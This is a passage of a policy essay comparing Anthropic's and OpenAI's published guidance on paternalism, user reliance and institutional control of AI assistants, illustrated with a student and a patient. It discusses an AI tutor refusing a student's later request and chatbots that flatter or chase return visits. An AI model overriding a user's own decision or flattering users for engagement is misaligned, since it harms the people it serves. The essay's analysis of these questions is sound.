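Laukkonen and colleagues would leave the choice of goals to "individual users and communities", but a user and their community can disagree. If a university's students vote to put study mode on every campus account, the majority has chosen its own goal, but Maya, a student who voted against it, may still feel that the others have imposed it on her. Someone therefore has to decide whose consent counts before the distinction between guidance and imposition is useful.

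One answer is to let schools, clinicians or public agencies set the goals. Parents can complain to a school board, patients can complain to the body that licenses their doctor, and voters can replace the government that runs Medicare. These institutions also know things a software company doesn't. Maya's teacher knows whether she will need algebra next year, and Tom's doctor can ask him about the boat. A school is also better placed than a company to decide how much priority to give struggling students, since it has to answer to their parents.

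But institutions have incentives of their own, as the cheating in Chicago's schools showed. They also buy the software, so a developer may care more about satisfying them than the people who use it. A school can reasonably choose goals for a 14-year-old, but authority over a child is a poor model for authority over a patient. Tom and his doctor should agree on his goals, and the app should then follow what they agreed.

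A public agency that pays for results can undermine such an agreement by making an organization lose money when Tom refuses. CMS could avoid this by leaving patients who make an informed refusal out of its ACCESS targets. Organizations would then be tempted to record difficult patients as refusers, so CMS would need an independent clinician to confirm at least a sample of the refusals.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

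Anthropic and OpenAI already let institutions limit what users can change. Anthropic calls businesses that build products with its models "operators". According to Askell and colleagues, an operator can restrict Claude's default behavior and stop users from altering it, although users keep some protections that no operator can remove. A school could apparently set Claude to give only hints and prevent students from changing that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar order at OpenAI. The company sets boundaries for its models, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Someone who uses an assistant through a school or an insurer may therefore have no right to override the institution's settings.

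OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The company announced the current version, dated October 29, 2026, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and expects to keep revising it. The two companies' positions on helping users are close:

| | Anthropic, for Claude | OpenAI, for its models |
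|---|---|---|
| Long-term interests | Give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests | Consider how users might respond to more information or more time to think |
| Reliance | Accept reliance that people would endorse on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Paternalism | Voice concerns, then respect users' decisions about their own lives | Help users reflect, without deciding for them what they "really" want |

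The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. This protects Tom from a coach that assumes he would eventually agree. It helps less with Maya, because nobody has to predict her choice. She chose study mode at noon and made a different choice at eleven, and OpenAI's example doesn't settle which should count.

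Under Anthropic's guidance, Maya's stated wish to improve is a reason for Claude to withhold the answer. But when a programmer asks for a bug fix that Claude disagrees with, Anthropic wants Claude to state its concerns and then do as the programmer asks. The most natural way to apply both parts of the guidance to Maya is for Claude to remind her of her plan and give her the answer if she still wants it. Anderson and colleagues' right to override leads to the same result.

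Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic concedes that clear rules make violations easier to identify. For example, an auditor could easily check whether a tutor followed a rule to give the answer the second time a student asks, but would struggle to check whether the tutor had used good judgment.

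Neither company has entirely given up satisfaction and engagement as targets. Anthropic wants people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", which a flattering chatbot can also achieve. In its 2025 statement of what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI still counted return visits, which can include daily visits from someone who can't decide what to eat without ChatGPT. If OpenAI succeeds in helping such people choose for themselves, return visits may fall. The 2025 statement's interest in return visits may then conflict with the Spec's aim of supporting people's agency, and neither determines which should take priority.

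### What the models actually do

These policies are statements of intent, and both companies admit that their models may not follow them. Askell and colleagues write that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. They also write that it covers general-access models but not every specialized one, so a health coach built on a specialized model might follow different rules. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

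OpenAI has published some evidence that training can bring a model's behavior closer to policy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. In sensitive conversations, the update reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's desired behavior by 65 to 80%. OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance. But OpenAI defined the desired behavior itself, and these scores again measure the replies, not their effects on users.

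*Who's in Charge?* studied Claude conversations from before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution has changed how Claude behaves. It found high ratings for conversations in which users might be handing over their judgment, so ratings may not reveal a breach of the policy on reliance.

OpenAI has also checked its policy against public opinion. It asked people to rank possible answers and compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Spec. The rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The participants were also judging the answers themselves, and Cheng's experiments with flattery showed that people can prefer an answer that does them no good.

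Outsiders could test the companies' promises about paternalism by acting out Maya's day. They would ask each model for help with studying at noon, demand the finished answer at eleven that night, and count how often it reminds them of the plan, gives the answer or refuses. This test would take an afternoon, but finding out which of those replies helps real students would require students who agreed to share their exam results and be asked again in June.
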